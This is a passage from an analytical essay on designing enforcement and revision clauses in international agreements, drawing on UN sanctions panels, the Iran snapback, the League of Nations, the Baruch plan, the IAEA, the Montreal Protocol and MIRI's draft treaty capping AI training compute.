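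Russia's veto of the panel's renewal ended the panel, and the three Western permanent members had no way to save it. The sanctions stayed in force without the panel that checked compliance, because any of those three members would have vetoed a Russian attempt to lift them. The drafters could have avoided this by writing that the panel exists for as long as the sanctions do.

In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can publish conclusions that a Russian expert would have fought to keep out of a UN report. But it has no UN mandate, so governments outside the group have less reason to answer its questions and can dismiss findings they dislike as the opinion of eleven countries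 on one side of the dispute.

### How the Iran snapback turned the veto round

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran faced both kinds of veto. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for an end to sanctions. If the Security Council lifted the sanctions permanently, Russia or China could veto reimposing them after a violation. If it lifted them only for short renewable periods, one Western government could end the relief by vetoing a renewal, even while Iran was complying, and Iran would have been very unlikely to sign on those terms.

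Their solution was the snapback in Resolution 2231, which works like this:

1. A state in the deal complains that another party is breaking it. The parties have up to 35 days to settle the matter among themselves, unless they all agree to take longer.
2. If that fails, the state notifies the Security Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance", and a 30-day clock starts.
3. The Council has to vote within that time on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
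4. Any permanent member can veto that resolution, including the one that complained.
5. If the Council has not adopted it by the end of the thirtieth day, the six sanctions resolutions of 2006 to 2010 apply again.

The trick is in the question put to the vote. Members do not vote on whether to restore sanctions, which Russia could veto, but on whether to continue the relief, which the United States, Britain or France can veto. Galbraith calls this kind of clause a trigger termination and breaks it into three parts: who may pull the trigger, what they must believe or prove, and how long it takes to work. She notes that no earlier resolution seems to have given such a power to individual states. (Germany could start the clock too, but it has no veto, so it would have needed a permanent member's veto or fewer than nine votes for continued relief.)

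The United States first tried to use the snapback clause in August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. The clause requires a notification from a state participating in the deal. Opinio Juris' *Pompeo's Attempt to "Snapback" UN Security Council Sanctions on Iran: Cut That Out!* (2020) objected to the attempt the day after the US notification. The United States argued that it still qualified because the Council's resolution listed it by name as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, the Council's president took no action, and almost no government treated the sanctions as restored.

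France, Germany and Britain had never left the deal. By the summer of 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far beyond the deal's limits, and had restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three governments gave notice on 28 August. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief got four votes out of fifteen. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes, and on 28 September the old sanctions came back.

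The timing was largely due to another clause, under which the snapback would expire on 18 October 2025. After that, the Europeans would have needed a new resolution and Russia's consent. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. When Iran did not satisfy them, they had to use the snapback before it expired or lose it permanently. Drafters who set an end date for such a power can expect pressure to use it shortly before that date.

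Iran, Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. They argue that the Europeans had themselves broken the deal by keeping their own sanctions, and had not properly followed the dispute procedure. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) accuses the three European governments, the European Union and the United States of systematically undermining both the deal and the resolution. In October 2025, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule, along with the sanctions.

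The European reading seems stronger. The text requires only that a participating state believe there was serious non-performance, and Iran's stockpile gave the Europeans good grounds to believe it, whoever had broken the deal first. But Galbraith had warned ten years earlier that if other states thought the snapback had been used in bad faith, they could treat the sanctions relief as still in force. The snapback let the Europeans win the vote without Russian or Chinese consent, but it could not make either government enforce the result. China's refusal matters a great deal because China buys most of Iran's exported oil.

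### What the voting rule does to the odds

A small calculation shows how strongly each default pulls. Suppose five states each hold a veto, and each has a 5 percent chance of blocking any given renewal. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them blocks is:

> 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

So a renewal passes 77 percent of the time, and the chance of passing five in a row is about 28 percent. Even if each member supports the body 95 percent of the time, it will probably not survive five renewals.

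Now suppose the mandate continues until all five states agree to end it. If the work is finished and each state is 80 percent likely to agree, a vote to end the mandate passes only 33 percent of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). If the work is unfinished and each state is 30 percent likely to agree, an early end is almost impossible.

The same arithmetic works for a rule that needs only four votes out of five, or three.

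| Votes needed | One renewal passes | Five in a row pass | Vote to end passes, each 80% likely to agree | Vote to end passes, each 30% likely to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 77% | 28% | 33% | 0.2% |
| Four of five | 98% | 89% | 74% | 3% |
| Three of five | 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 16% |

Requiring four votes instead of five makes a useful body much safer from closure and makes one that has finished its work much easier to close. Closing a body before its work is done remains unlikely.

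Real governments do not decide independently. If two allies tend to block the same renewals, or one state holds the same view year after year, the chance of five renewals in a row is higher than 28 percent. The assumption of a steady 5 percent chance of a block is more misleading than the assumption of independence. Russia supported the Syria inquiry in 2015 but vetoed its renewal three times in 2017, after the investigators had blamed Russia's ally. The chance of a block rises sharply when a body finds a violation, which is when the other members most need it to continue.

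### Rules between the two defaults

A supermajority rule like Caron's is the simplest compromise, and states founding a new body by treaty can adopt one without asking the Security Council. But the most powerful members may be hard to persuade. The United States and China would be the two most important parties to almost any treaty on AI training, and either might refuse to let other states outvote it on whether inspectors stay in its data centres. A state that loses the vote can also withdraw, if the treaty allows it. A supermajority rule probably works best where the members who might lose would rather accept the result than leave.

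Drafters could bar a state from voting on a body that is investigating it. The UN Charter has a similar rule, which requires parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but the rule does not cover sanctions. A ban on voting by states under investigation might have kept Russia from closing the North Korea panel. It would not have stopped Russia from ending the Syria inquiry, because the accused government was Russia's ally and had no seat on the Council.

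Another way to avoid a veto is to let an outside official's finding end the measure. In 1995 the Council tied the end of its arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia to a report from the Secretary-General that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed their peace agreement, a fact anyone could check. A condition that will still make sense years later is harder to write. In 1999 the Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban that were to end when the Secretary-General reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden to face trial. As Galbraith observes, bin Laden's death made that impossible.

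She also suggests trading off who can use a trigger, on what grounds and how quickly. The Secretary-General might have wide discretion to end a measure at a week's notice, or any two permanent members might end it after two months if they found it failed a specific test. She estimates that the two versions could be about equally easy to use, but that other governments would find the Secretary-General's decision more legitimate. For most resolutions, she wants a higher bar than the Iran deal's, where one state's belief was enough to activate the trigger.

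Drafters can also limit the damage from a failed renewal by writing a wind-down period into the original mandate, so that it doesn't need a separate vote. Japan's proposed 30-day extension of the Syria inquiry was meant to limit the damage in this way, but it needed its own vote, so Russia could veto it. A wind-down period would let investigators finish open cases and hand over their evidence, and would give governments time to set up a successor before the staff find other jobs.

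The text can also limit what lapses. When the lake office's schedule of fines expires, the penalties end but the inspections continue. The drawback is that a renewal becomes easier to block, because a government that objects only to penalties no longer has to take the blame for ending inspections too. That seems worth accepting, given what happened with North Korea.

For the lake office, the three governments could combine several of these:

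> The office shall continue until two of the three governments vote to close it. If they do, it shall have twelve months to complete its open investigations and publish the results. The power to impose fines ends on 1 June 2036 unless two governments vote to renew it. A government may not vote on either question while the office is investigating a boat that the government owns.

The last sentence covers only government boats because almost every government will have some private citizen under investigation, so a wider ban could leave nobody able to vote.

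## Fixing what follows when a violation is found

Suppose the lake office has survived every vote on its future, and its inspector finds an 80-horsepower engine in a harbour. Drafters can settle what happens next in three ways. They can give the office a reporting mandate, so that it reports what it found to the three governments, which decide what to do. They can write a fixed list of responses into the text, such as a fine of 2,000 dollars for a first offence, 10,000 for a second and a ban from every harbour for a third. Or they can give the office or the governments an open-ended duty to do whatever is necessary to get the engine off the lake.

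An open-ended duty should deter cheating best if people believe it, because no owner can work out the consequences of a violation in advance and decide to accept them. It is also the hardest for governments to accept, since they sign without knowing whether they will have to send a letter or a patrol boat. In 1924 the members of the League of Nations came close to accepting such a duty for any war one of them started.

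### The Geneva Protocol

Under the League's Covenant, the Council could only recommend what forces members should send against a state that went to war illegally. In 1921 the Assembly decided that each member would judge for itself whether a state had broken the Covenant. On 2 October 1924 the Assembly unanimously recommended a stricter agreement, the Geneva Protocol. Miller, an American lawyer who had helped draft the Covenant, analyzed the Protocol's legal effect in *The Geneva Protocol* (1925).

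The Protocol banned nearly all war between its members and gave them procedures for settling every dispute. If fighting broke out and the Council could not agree at once on who was to blame, it would order an armistice, and any state that refused to stop fighting would count as the aggressor. The Council would then call on the members to apply sanctions. Each member had to cooperate "loyally and effectively" in resisting the aggression, as far as its geography and armaments allowed.

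Miller concluded that this was the League's first definite military commitment. It was definite only in requiring members to do something, since the text did not fix how much. Britain could send five destroyers or its entire Grand Fleet, he wrote, but would be acting in bad faith if it refused to send even a gunboat. A member could tell the Council in advance what forces it would provide, which he thought would cap its obligation, but the Protocol did not require this.

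The best argument for the Protocol was that governments would not reduce their armies until others had promised to defend them, and that a promise covering only some borders would invite attacks on the rest. Small states with strong neighbours had the most to gain from the Protocol's guarantee, which would start only when a conference had adopted a plan for disarmament.

Britain's Labour government had helped negotiate the Protocol, but it lost office that autumn. On 12 March 1925 the new Foreign Secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the Council that Britain would not accept the Protocol. Reuters' *Protocol Rejected* reported that he complained the changes aimed at "theoretical completeness rather than practical effect" and said that Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India could not accept it either. He proposed supplementing the Covenant with "special arrangements" for special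 needs.

Britain had a stronger argument than that complaint. The United States was outside the League, so a League blockade would have had to stop American ships, mostly using the British navy. A government that promises to fight everywhere, when everyone knows it would not, also makes its promises to defend the places it cares about less believable. In September, according to the Press Association's *Britain and League*, Chamberlain added that the League's fundamental purpose was to prevent an offence, though punishment might sometimes be necessary.

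Hansard records one critic in the Commons calling this a return to the "discredited and dangerous policy of separate and limited alliances". The refusal felt like "the pronouncement of a death sentence" to delegates from central Europe, according to an Irish memorandum in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy.

Both sides may have overestimated what the Protocol would have required. As Miller read it, the duty had no upper limit, but it arose only if the governments on the Council agreed unanimously to call for sanctions. Britain had a permanent seat, so it could have blocked any call it disliked. The Protocol could also be read as making the call automatic once a state had refused an armistice.

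### Locarno and the Rhineland

Britain got its special arrangement at Locarno, Switzerland, in October 1925. Germany promised not to attack France or Belgium, and they promised not to attack Germany. Germany also agreed to keep its army out of the Rhineland, the area along its western border that the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarised. Britain and Italy guaranteed these promises. If the League Council found a violation, Britain and Italy would each help the victim immediately. If the violation was flagrant, each would help without waiting for the Council, once it was satisfied that the act was unprovoked and that immediate action was necessary.

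Locarno limited where Britain might have to act, but not how much help it would owe there. Britain did not guarantee Germany's eastern borders. Chamberlain had written privately that year that no British government would ever risk the bones of a British grenadier for the Polish Corridor, the strip of land that gave Poland access to the sea.

On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland. The treaty defined this as a violation, and the Council confirmed on 19 March that Germany had committed one. French commanders had told their government that expelling the troops could require a general mobilisation, and the government was unwilling to order one alone. France asked Britain to support sanctions, and Britain refused. Italy was itself under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia. Britain repeated its promise to help France and Belgium if Germany attacked them, and held talks with their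 military staffs, but the German troops stayed.

Britain signed Locarno because its scope was narrow, but did not act when Germany violated it. A defender could reply that Britain never abandoned the core of the guarantee, which was to fight if Germany invaded France or Belgium. The preventive part failed. Germany had moved soldiers within its own territory, which harmed nobody that day but made a later attack easier to prepare and harder to resist. A breach of a training cap would look much the same, because a state would be running computers in its own data centres. Governments seem less willing to use force against a step that increases a future danger than against an attack.

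The Covenant's general guarantee did no better. After Italy invaded Ethiopia, about fifty League members imposed economic sanctions, but they left out oil and lifted the sanctions in July 1936. This was not a fair test of the Protocol, which would have imposed a firmer duty, but the governments that avoided an oil embargo would probably have found a way to avoid one under the Protocol too. Limiting its promise also did not keep Britain out of war elsewhere. It declined to protect Poland in 1925, but guaranteed it in March 1939 and went to war over it that September.

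### Punishment without a veto

The Americans who planned the control of atomic energy in 1946 knew this record. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his representative, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. It kept the international authority that the Acheson-Lilienthal report had proposed but added penalties, because Baruch wanted "an international law with teeth in it".

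Baruch listed five offences: illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb, illegally possessing or separating material for one, seizing the authority's plants, wilfully interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. Punishment was to be immediate and certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. But he did not specify the punishment, which could be as severe as the nations wished.

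The case for the penalties was that the United States would be giving up a weapon that nobody else had. Once the authority was working, Americans would have only the treaty to protect them from a state that cheated. If that state could veto its own punishment, the treaty would protect them only from countries without a veto.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected any change to the veto. Most members of the Security Council were then friendly to the United States, and without the veto they could have voted for penalties against the Soviet Union, in principle including war. He also objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was running, while other countries would have to open their mines and plants first. He proposed instead a treaty that would ban atomic weapons at once and require states to destroy their bombs within three months. Each government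 would punish violations under its own laws.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and the talks continued without result until 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The penalties were probably not the main reason for the failure. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his government also objected to foreigners owning its mines and plants. It would quite likely have refused the plan even without the penalties. But the demand to remove the veto gave it an easy reason to refuse, which is why Dean Acheson had opposed the demand. He also thought removing the veto would gain little, because only a war could punish a great power that built bombs in defiance of the treaty, and other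 governments would not decide whether to fight one by counting votes in the Council.

### The IAEA and North Korea

When governments founded the IAEA eleven years later, they gave it a mandate to report violations and impose a few small penalties. If inspectors find that a state has broken its obligations, the agency's governing board calls on the state to correct the problem and reports the matter to the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the board can cut off the agency's technical help, ask for the return of material the agency supplied, and suspend the state's membership rights. Anything stronger is up to the Security Council or individual governments.

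North Korea has tested this arrangement more severely than any other state. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in from 1992. They soon found that its account of how much plutonium it had separated did not match their samples. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, partly because of American satellite images. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

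The board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April 1993. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The United States considered sanctions and air strikes, but in 1994 it made a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. The board reported North Korea again in February, but the Council took no action. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, and five days later the Council imposed broad sanctions, thirteen and a half years after the first report.

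The inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, but the response failed because governments disagreed about the risks of acting. North Korea used the delay to build a bomb, which is a fair criticism of reporting mandates. But the freedom to choose a response also allowed the 1994 deal, which stopped plutonium production for eight years. A duty to punish North Korea in 1993 would have ruled out that deal and might have led to war, with Seoul in range of North Korean artillery.

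Separating findings from responses also helps inspectors. If every finding of a violation led automatically to force, a state under suspicion would have more reason to keep inspectors out, and governments that feared a war would press inspectors to find nothing.

### Penalties fixed in advance

A fixed list of responses avoids both the delay and the unlimited commitment. Members know the most they can be asked to do, and a violator cannot escape a response by dividing them over what to do next. However, a violator also knows in advance what responses it could face.

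Suppose a ferry owner on the lake earns an extra 6,000 dollars each summer with an illegal engine, and inspectors catch half of these engines. The fine has to be above 12,000 dollars to deter the owner, who has only a one-in-two chance of paying it. If inspectors catch one engine in ten, the fine has to be above 60,000. A fine that was high enough when the governments signed can become too low if the ferry trade grows or the office loses an inspector. In AI, the possible gain from cheating might be a decisive lead over rival states, which no fine would match.

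States can also leave before a penalty applies. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that exceeded its emissions target for 2008 to 2012 had to make up 1.3 tonnes in the next period for every excess tonne. Canada, which was far above its target, gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, before anyone could apply the penalty. Drafters can prevent this by keeping a state liable for any breach it committed as a member, though they still need a way to enforce the penalty against a state that has left.

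### The draft treaty on superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that humanity will die out if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like present methods. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. An online supplement to the book includes MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban the development of superintelligence and cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP.

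MIRI's *Article III* would create an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. All members would meet at least once a year in a conference where each has one vote. A 15-seat Executive Council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected for two years. A Technical Secretariat would carry out inspections. No state would have a veto. A majority of the Executive Council, with a quorum of ten, could approve a short-notice inspection or find a violation. Six votes might therefore be enough to find that a great power had broken the treaty, but this depends on whether the majority is of all fifteen members or of those present, which the article does not specify and drafters should settle before anyone signs.

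The draft has two tracks for responding to a violation. On the slower one, a state that suspects another state of a violation notifies both that state and the agency. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If this does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

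A state can also take Protective Actions without such a recommendation. Under MIRI's *Article XII*, any member may act when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other group, whether or not it is a member, is trying or about to try to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits. The permitted actions include sabotaging the project by cyberattack, seizing chips, and destroying AI hardware by military force. They must be necessary, proportionate, and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans, or an appeal to the Security Council.

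Article XII also bars the attacker from using the threat as a pretext to take territory or change a government, and requires it to limit harm to civilians where practical. The attacker must publicly state what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the agency certifies that the dangerous work has ended. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can use its powers against the state that acted if it finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate.

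The permission is much broader than it looks because MIRI specifies in another clause that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A state that repeated that run without permission would therefore fall within Article XII, although nobody thinks DeepSeek-R1 is a superintelligence. The state's only protection would be the requirement that any action be necessary and proportionate.

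The treaty has no end date, and a state that leaves it remains subject to Article XII. The state must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment or disable them under the agency's supervision. If it later tries to build superintelligence, members may act against it as they may against any other state. MIRI cites as precedent the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea, which followed its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is a weak precedent, because North Korea was still a member of the United Nations, and the Council's authority over it came from the UN Charter. The AI treaty would have no such authority over a state that had left it, since a treaty normally binds only its parties.

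### The authors' defence

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI and wrote a revised version of the draft, conclude that enforcement has to be global, mainly because they believe superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. If only the United States stopped, they think, a Chinese company might take about six months to catch up. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban on others, the next developer might take a couple of years. They think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act.

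MIRI concedes that a treaty could leave Protective Actions unmentioned, as similar agreements often do. Its draft spells them out because it relies on them for deterrence, and because writing the permission down allows the treaty to limit it. States sometimes attack weapons programmes with or without a treaty. MIRI's examples include the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

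Those examples show that states use force, but no treaty authorised the attacks in advance. A commenter on a forum copy of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member that has not attacked first. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, describes a school of lawyers who think this right begins only after an armed attack. There is one good precedent for a broader right. The UN Atomic Energy Commission noted in its December 1946 report that a violation of an atomic treaty might be grave enough to trigger the right of self-defence, but states never adopted that treaty.

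Another reason to let states act before the Executive Council has met is that a breach can happen quickly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, would reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours at half its rated speed, while a suspect would have 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint. The cap is deliberately cautious, so a run that crosses it would not necessarily be dangerous that day. But the response window, the time a state has to act after a rival begins a secret breach, could still be shorter than any committee procedure. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving AI chips in existence shortens this window. They estimate that if the world had dismantled its chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

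### Whether states would sign it or carry it out

Critics of open-ended enforcement say that governments will not accept an unlimited duty, or will accept it and then not carry it out. Elihu Root made this argument about the League's guarantee in 1919, and Britain acted on it in 1925. The objection only partly applies to the MIRI draft, because under Article XII a member "may" act.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the revised version does not oblige members to enforce the ban against non-members, but they must assist "reasonable measures" by others or at least not impede them. MIRI expects states to enforce the ban out of self-interest, since a state that believes superintelligence would kill its people has reason enough to stop it.

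That answers the complaint about an unlimited duty, but it weakens the deterrent because a permission does not assign the job to anyone. Each member may hope that another will carry out the strike and face the consequences, much as France and Britain each declined to move first in 1936. If the violator has nuclear weapons, every member has a strong reason to hold back, and Acheson's point about great powers applies again. Article XII would therefore probably threaten weak states more than strong ones, although strong states are more likely to build superintelligence.

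Signing would still be a large commitment. Each member would give every other member permission to attack its data centres on "credible evidence", and the attacker would be the first to judge that evidence. The United States and Britain thought they had such evidence about Iraq's weapons in 2003. The Executive Council could review a mistaken strike and condemn it, but could not undo the damage.

Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. They propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency and information sharing. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* suggests that ratification "might not be so hard" once the world is more aware of the danger. That may be right, since governments have accepted intrusive inspections after a scare. But awareness alone did not produce agreement in 1946, when the United States and the Soviet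 Union both knew what an atomic bomb could do.

The revised version also replaces the fifteen-member council with one that initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus. Each would find this easier to sign because neither could be outvoted. But each could also block a short-notice inspection of its own sites, which is the problem Baruch wanted to remove. Article XII would still let either country act on its own evidence, but the agreement would then rely on the threat of force in the cases where its inspectors could not get in.

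A drafter who wants more than a report but less than an open-ended duty could fix a minimum response and leave the rest to later decisions. For example, once the inspectors confirm a breach of the training cap, every other member would have to stop selling AI chips and chip-making equipment to the violator until the inspectors certify that the breach has ended. Members could agree on heavier measures, but none would have to take part. The sales ban would not stop a training run on chips the violator already owns, and most of the cost would fall on the few countries that make the chips and machines, so the others might have to compensate them. A fixed minimum response would still have given the Security Council's members less to argue about in 1993, because the first step would have followed from the inspectors' finding without a vote.

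## Letting the body revise its technical limits

An automatic response to a breach of the training cap can be no more effective than the cap itself. Suppose boatbuilders on the lake learn to make lighter hulls, and within a few years a 50-horsepower engine drives a boat as fast as an 80-horsepower engine did when the governments signed. Every boat is legal, but swimmers are no safer than they were before the agreement. The governments wanted to limit speed, but they capped horsepower because an inspector can measure it in a harbour.

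A training cap has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict its abilities before training it, so they limit compute as "an available proxy". The proxy gets worse whenever somebody finds a way to train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

### How a fixed number ages

The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Developers must report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve it in writing. Runs below this monitoring threshold don't need permission.

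Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g every year. The line is a hundredth of the cap, so a model that needs a run at the cap today will fit below the line after t years, where:

> t = log 100 / log g

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a run of 10^22 FLOP will match today's 10^24 FLOP run in 4.2 years. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. So a little over four years after the treaty took effect, a small company could train, in a week and without permission, a model as capable as the largest one the treaty allowed on its first day. The models allowed under the 10^24 FLOP cap would also improve at the same rate. After about 15 months, a run at the cap could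 match DeepSeek-R1, which took four times as much compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a run at today's cap fits below the line |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 8.4 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 1.7 |
| 60 times | 1.1 |

Scher and colleagues take the factor of 3 from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from five to fourteen months, which puts t between 2.8 and 7.8 years. Scores at predicting text are an indirect guide to dangerous abilities.

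The faster rates in the table are assumptions for testing a draft. The sixfold rate is just above the top of Ho and colleagues' range. A gain of 16-fold or more in one year would probably require a major invention. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold by itself. An invention of that size, combined with the usual threefold yearly gain, would give a total of about 22-fold. Two such inventions in one year would by themselves give about 52-fold. Such a pace might not last, but a year or two of it would be enough to make the monitoring line useless.

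The slowest rate is what a ban on research might achieve. If a ban doubled the time the compute requirement takes to halve, the yearly gain would drop from 3 to about 1.7 and t would double to 8.4 years. The draft restricts research into more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that capabilities come from both compute and algorithms, so a limit on one alone lets progress continue through the other. Inspectors would also approve runs above the monitoring line only if those runs used whitelisted methods, so a new algorithm would not automatically increase what developers could do under the cap.

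Nobody knows how much a research ban would slow progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which seems few enough to track, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They also expect that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on alternatives to current methods. If some researchers evaded the ban, progress would be slower but harder for the body to see, because it would happen in secret. The technical limit would still become outdated, and somebody would need the power to change it.

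### Who could change it

The treaty's parties can keep the power to change the cap themselves, through amendments that each government ratifies. The argument for this is that governments should consent to a cap that limits what their companies may build and, under Article XII of the MIRI draft, helps determine whose data centres other states may attack. But ratification is slow, and states that have not ratified may still be following the old cap. Even the draft's review conferences, held every three years, would be far apart. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold between conferences.

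The parties can instead agree in advance that a vote among them will bind everyone. This is quicker and keeps all members under the same limit, but a state may be bound by a limit it voted against.

The body's technical staff could act fastest and would know the most, since they would be testing the models that developers train under the cap. They would also be the least accountable. They could expand their own work by lowering the threshold, and a government that wants a different limit could pressure a few officials more easily than a hundred parliaments.

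### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its parties make changes through both amendments and binding votes. Its first version required them to cut their use of the main chemicals to half of 1986 levels. Article 2 lets the parties change such figures through an "adjustment". They must base it on scientific and technical assessments, and every party must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting where they will consider it. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote.

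At first, the two-thirds majority needed for an adjustment also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. An amendment reproduced by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties, so neither group can impose a change on the other. An adjustment binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after they are notified, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

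The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments adopted at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The first set, adopted in London, turned the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and the second brought the date for the main chemicals forward to 1996. Other changes were tiny, such as one in 1995 that replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the limit on one group of substitutes, as the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows.

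Adjustments can change the limits on chemicals that the protocol already controls, but they can't add new ones. When the parties wanted to control hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate, they had to adopt the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which binds only states that ratify it. An AI treaty could likewise let a vote change the FLOP figure but require an amendment to extend the cap to other activities, such as running finished models.

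The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is fast for a treaty. The London adjustments of 29 June 1990 entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Including six months' notice before the meeting, the process takes about 14 months. If the compute requirement fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 3.7 in that time, and a cap with some safety margin could allow for that. Governments could agree on adjustments partly because industry kept finding affordable substitutes for the banned chemicals. A lower training cap might leave developers without a substitute, so the votes would be harder to win.

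### Novichok and the chemical schedules

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also have a simplified procedure for technical changes, but they did not use it to add a chemical to the convention's schedules for more than 22 years. The schedules list the chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018 somebody poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on the schedules.

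Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, reports that within weeks several governments were calling on the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to prepare a change to the annex. They had not fully appreciated that only a member state could formally propose one. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so on 16 October 2018. The organisation's head evaluated the proposal, and its Executive Council approved it by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it.

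Members then had 90 days to object. Russia objected on 9 April, which sent the matter to the full conference of members. Russia had also made its own proposal, which the Council voted down, largely because the staff found that one of its five parts did not meet the criteria. Russia revised it, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. They added novichoks and another family of nerve agents, the carbamates (Costanzi Research). The new schedule took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW 2019).

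The change took almost 20 months from proposal to effect. If a training cap took that long to revise, the compute requirement would fall about sixfold in the meantime. A drafter could save some of that time by letting the technical staff make formal proposals themselves.

The delay did less harm than it might have, because the convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. Inspectors use the lists only to decide where to look. The general ban is useful because people may try to work around a list. In August 2020, two months after the new schedule took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed. An AI treaty needs a general ban in addition to its numerical limit for the same reason. The MIRI draft bans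 developing superintelligence by any means, but that ban is harder to apply because nobody can yet test whether a training run would lead to superintelligence.

### The European Commission's renewable power

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models take on extra duties when training a model takes more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(3) empowers the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend this threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. A mistake in setting this threshold does less harm than a mistake in setting a cap, because developers may still exceed the threshold.

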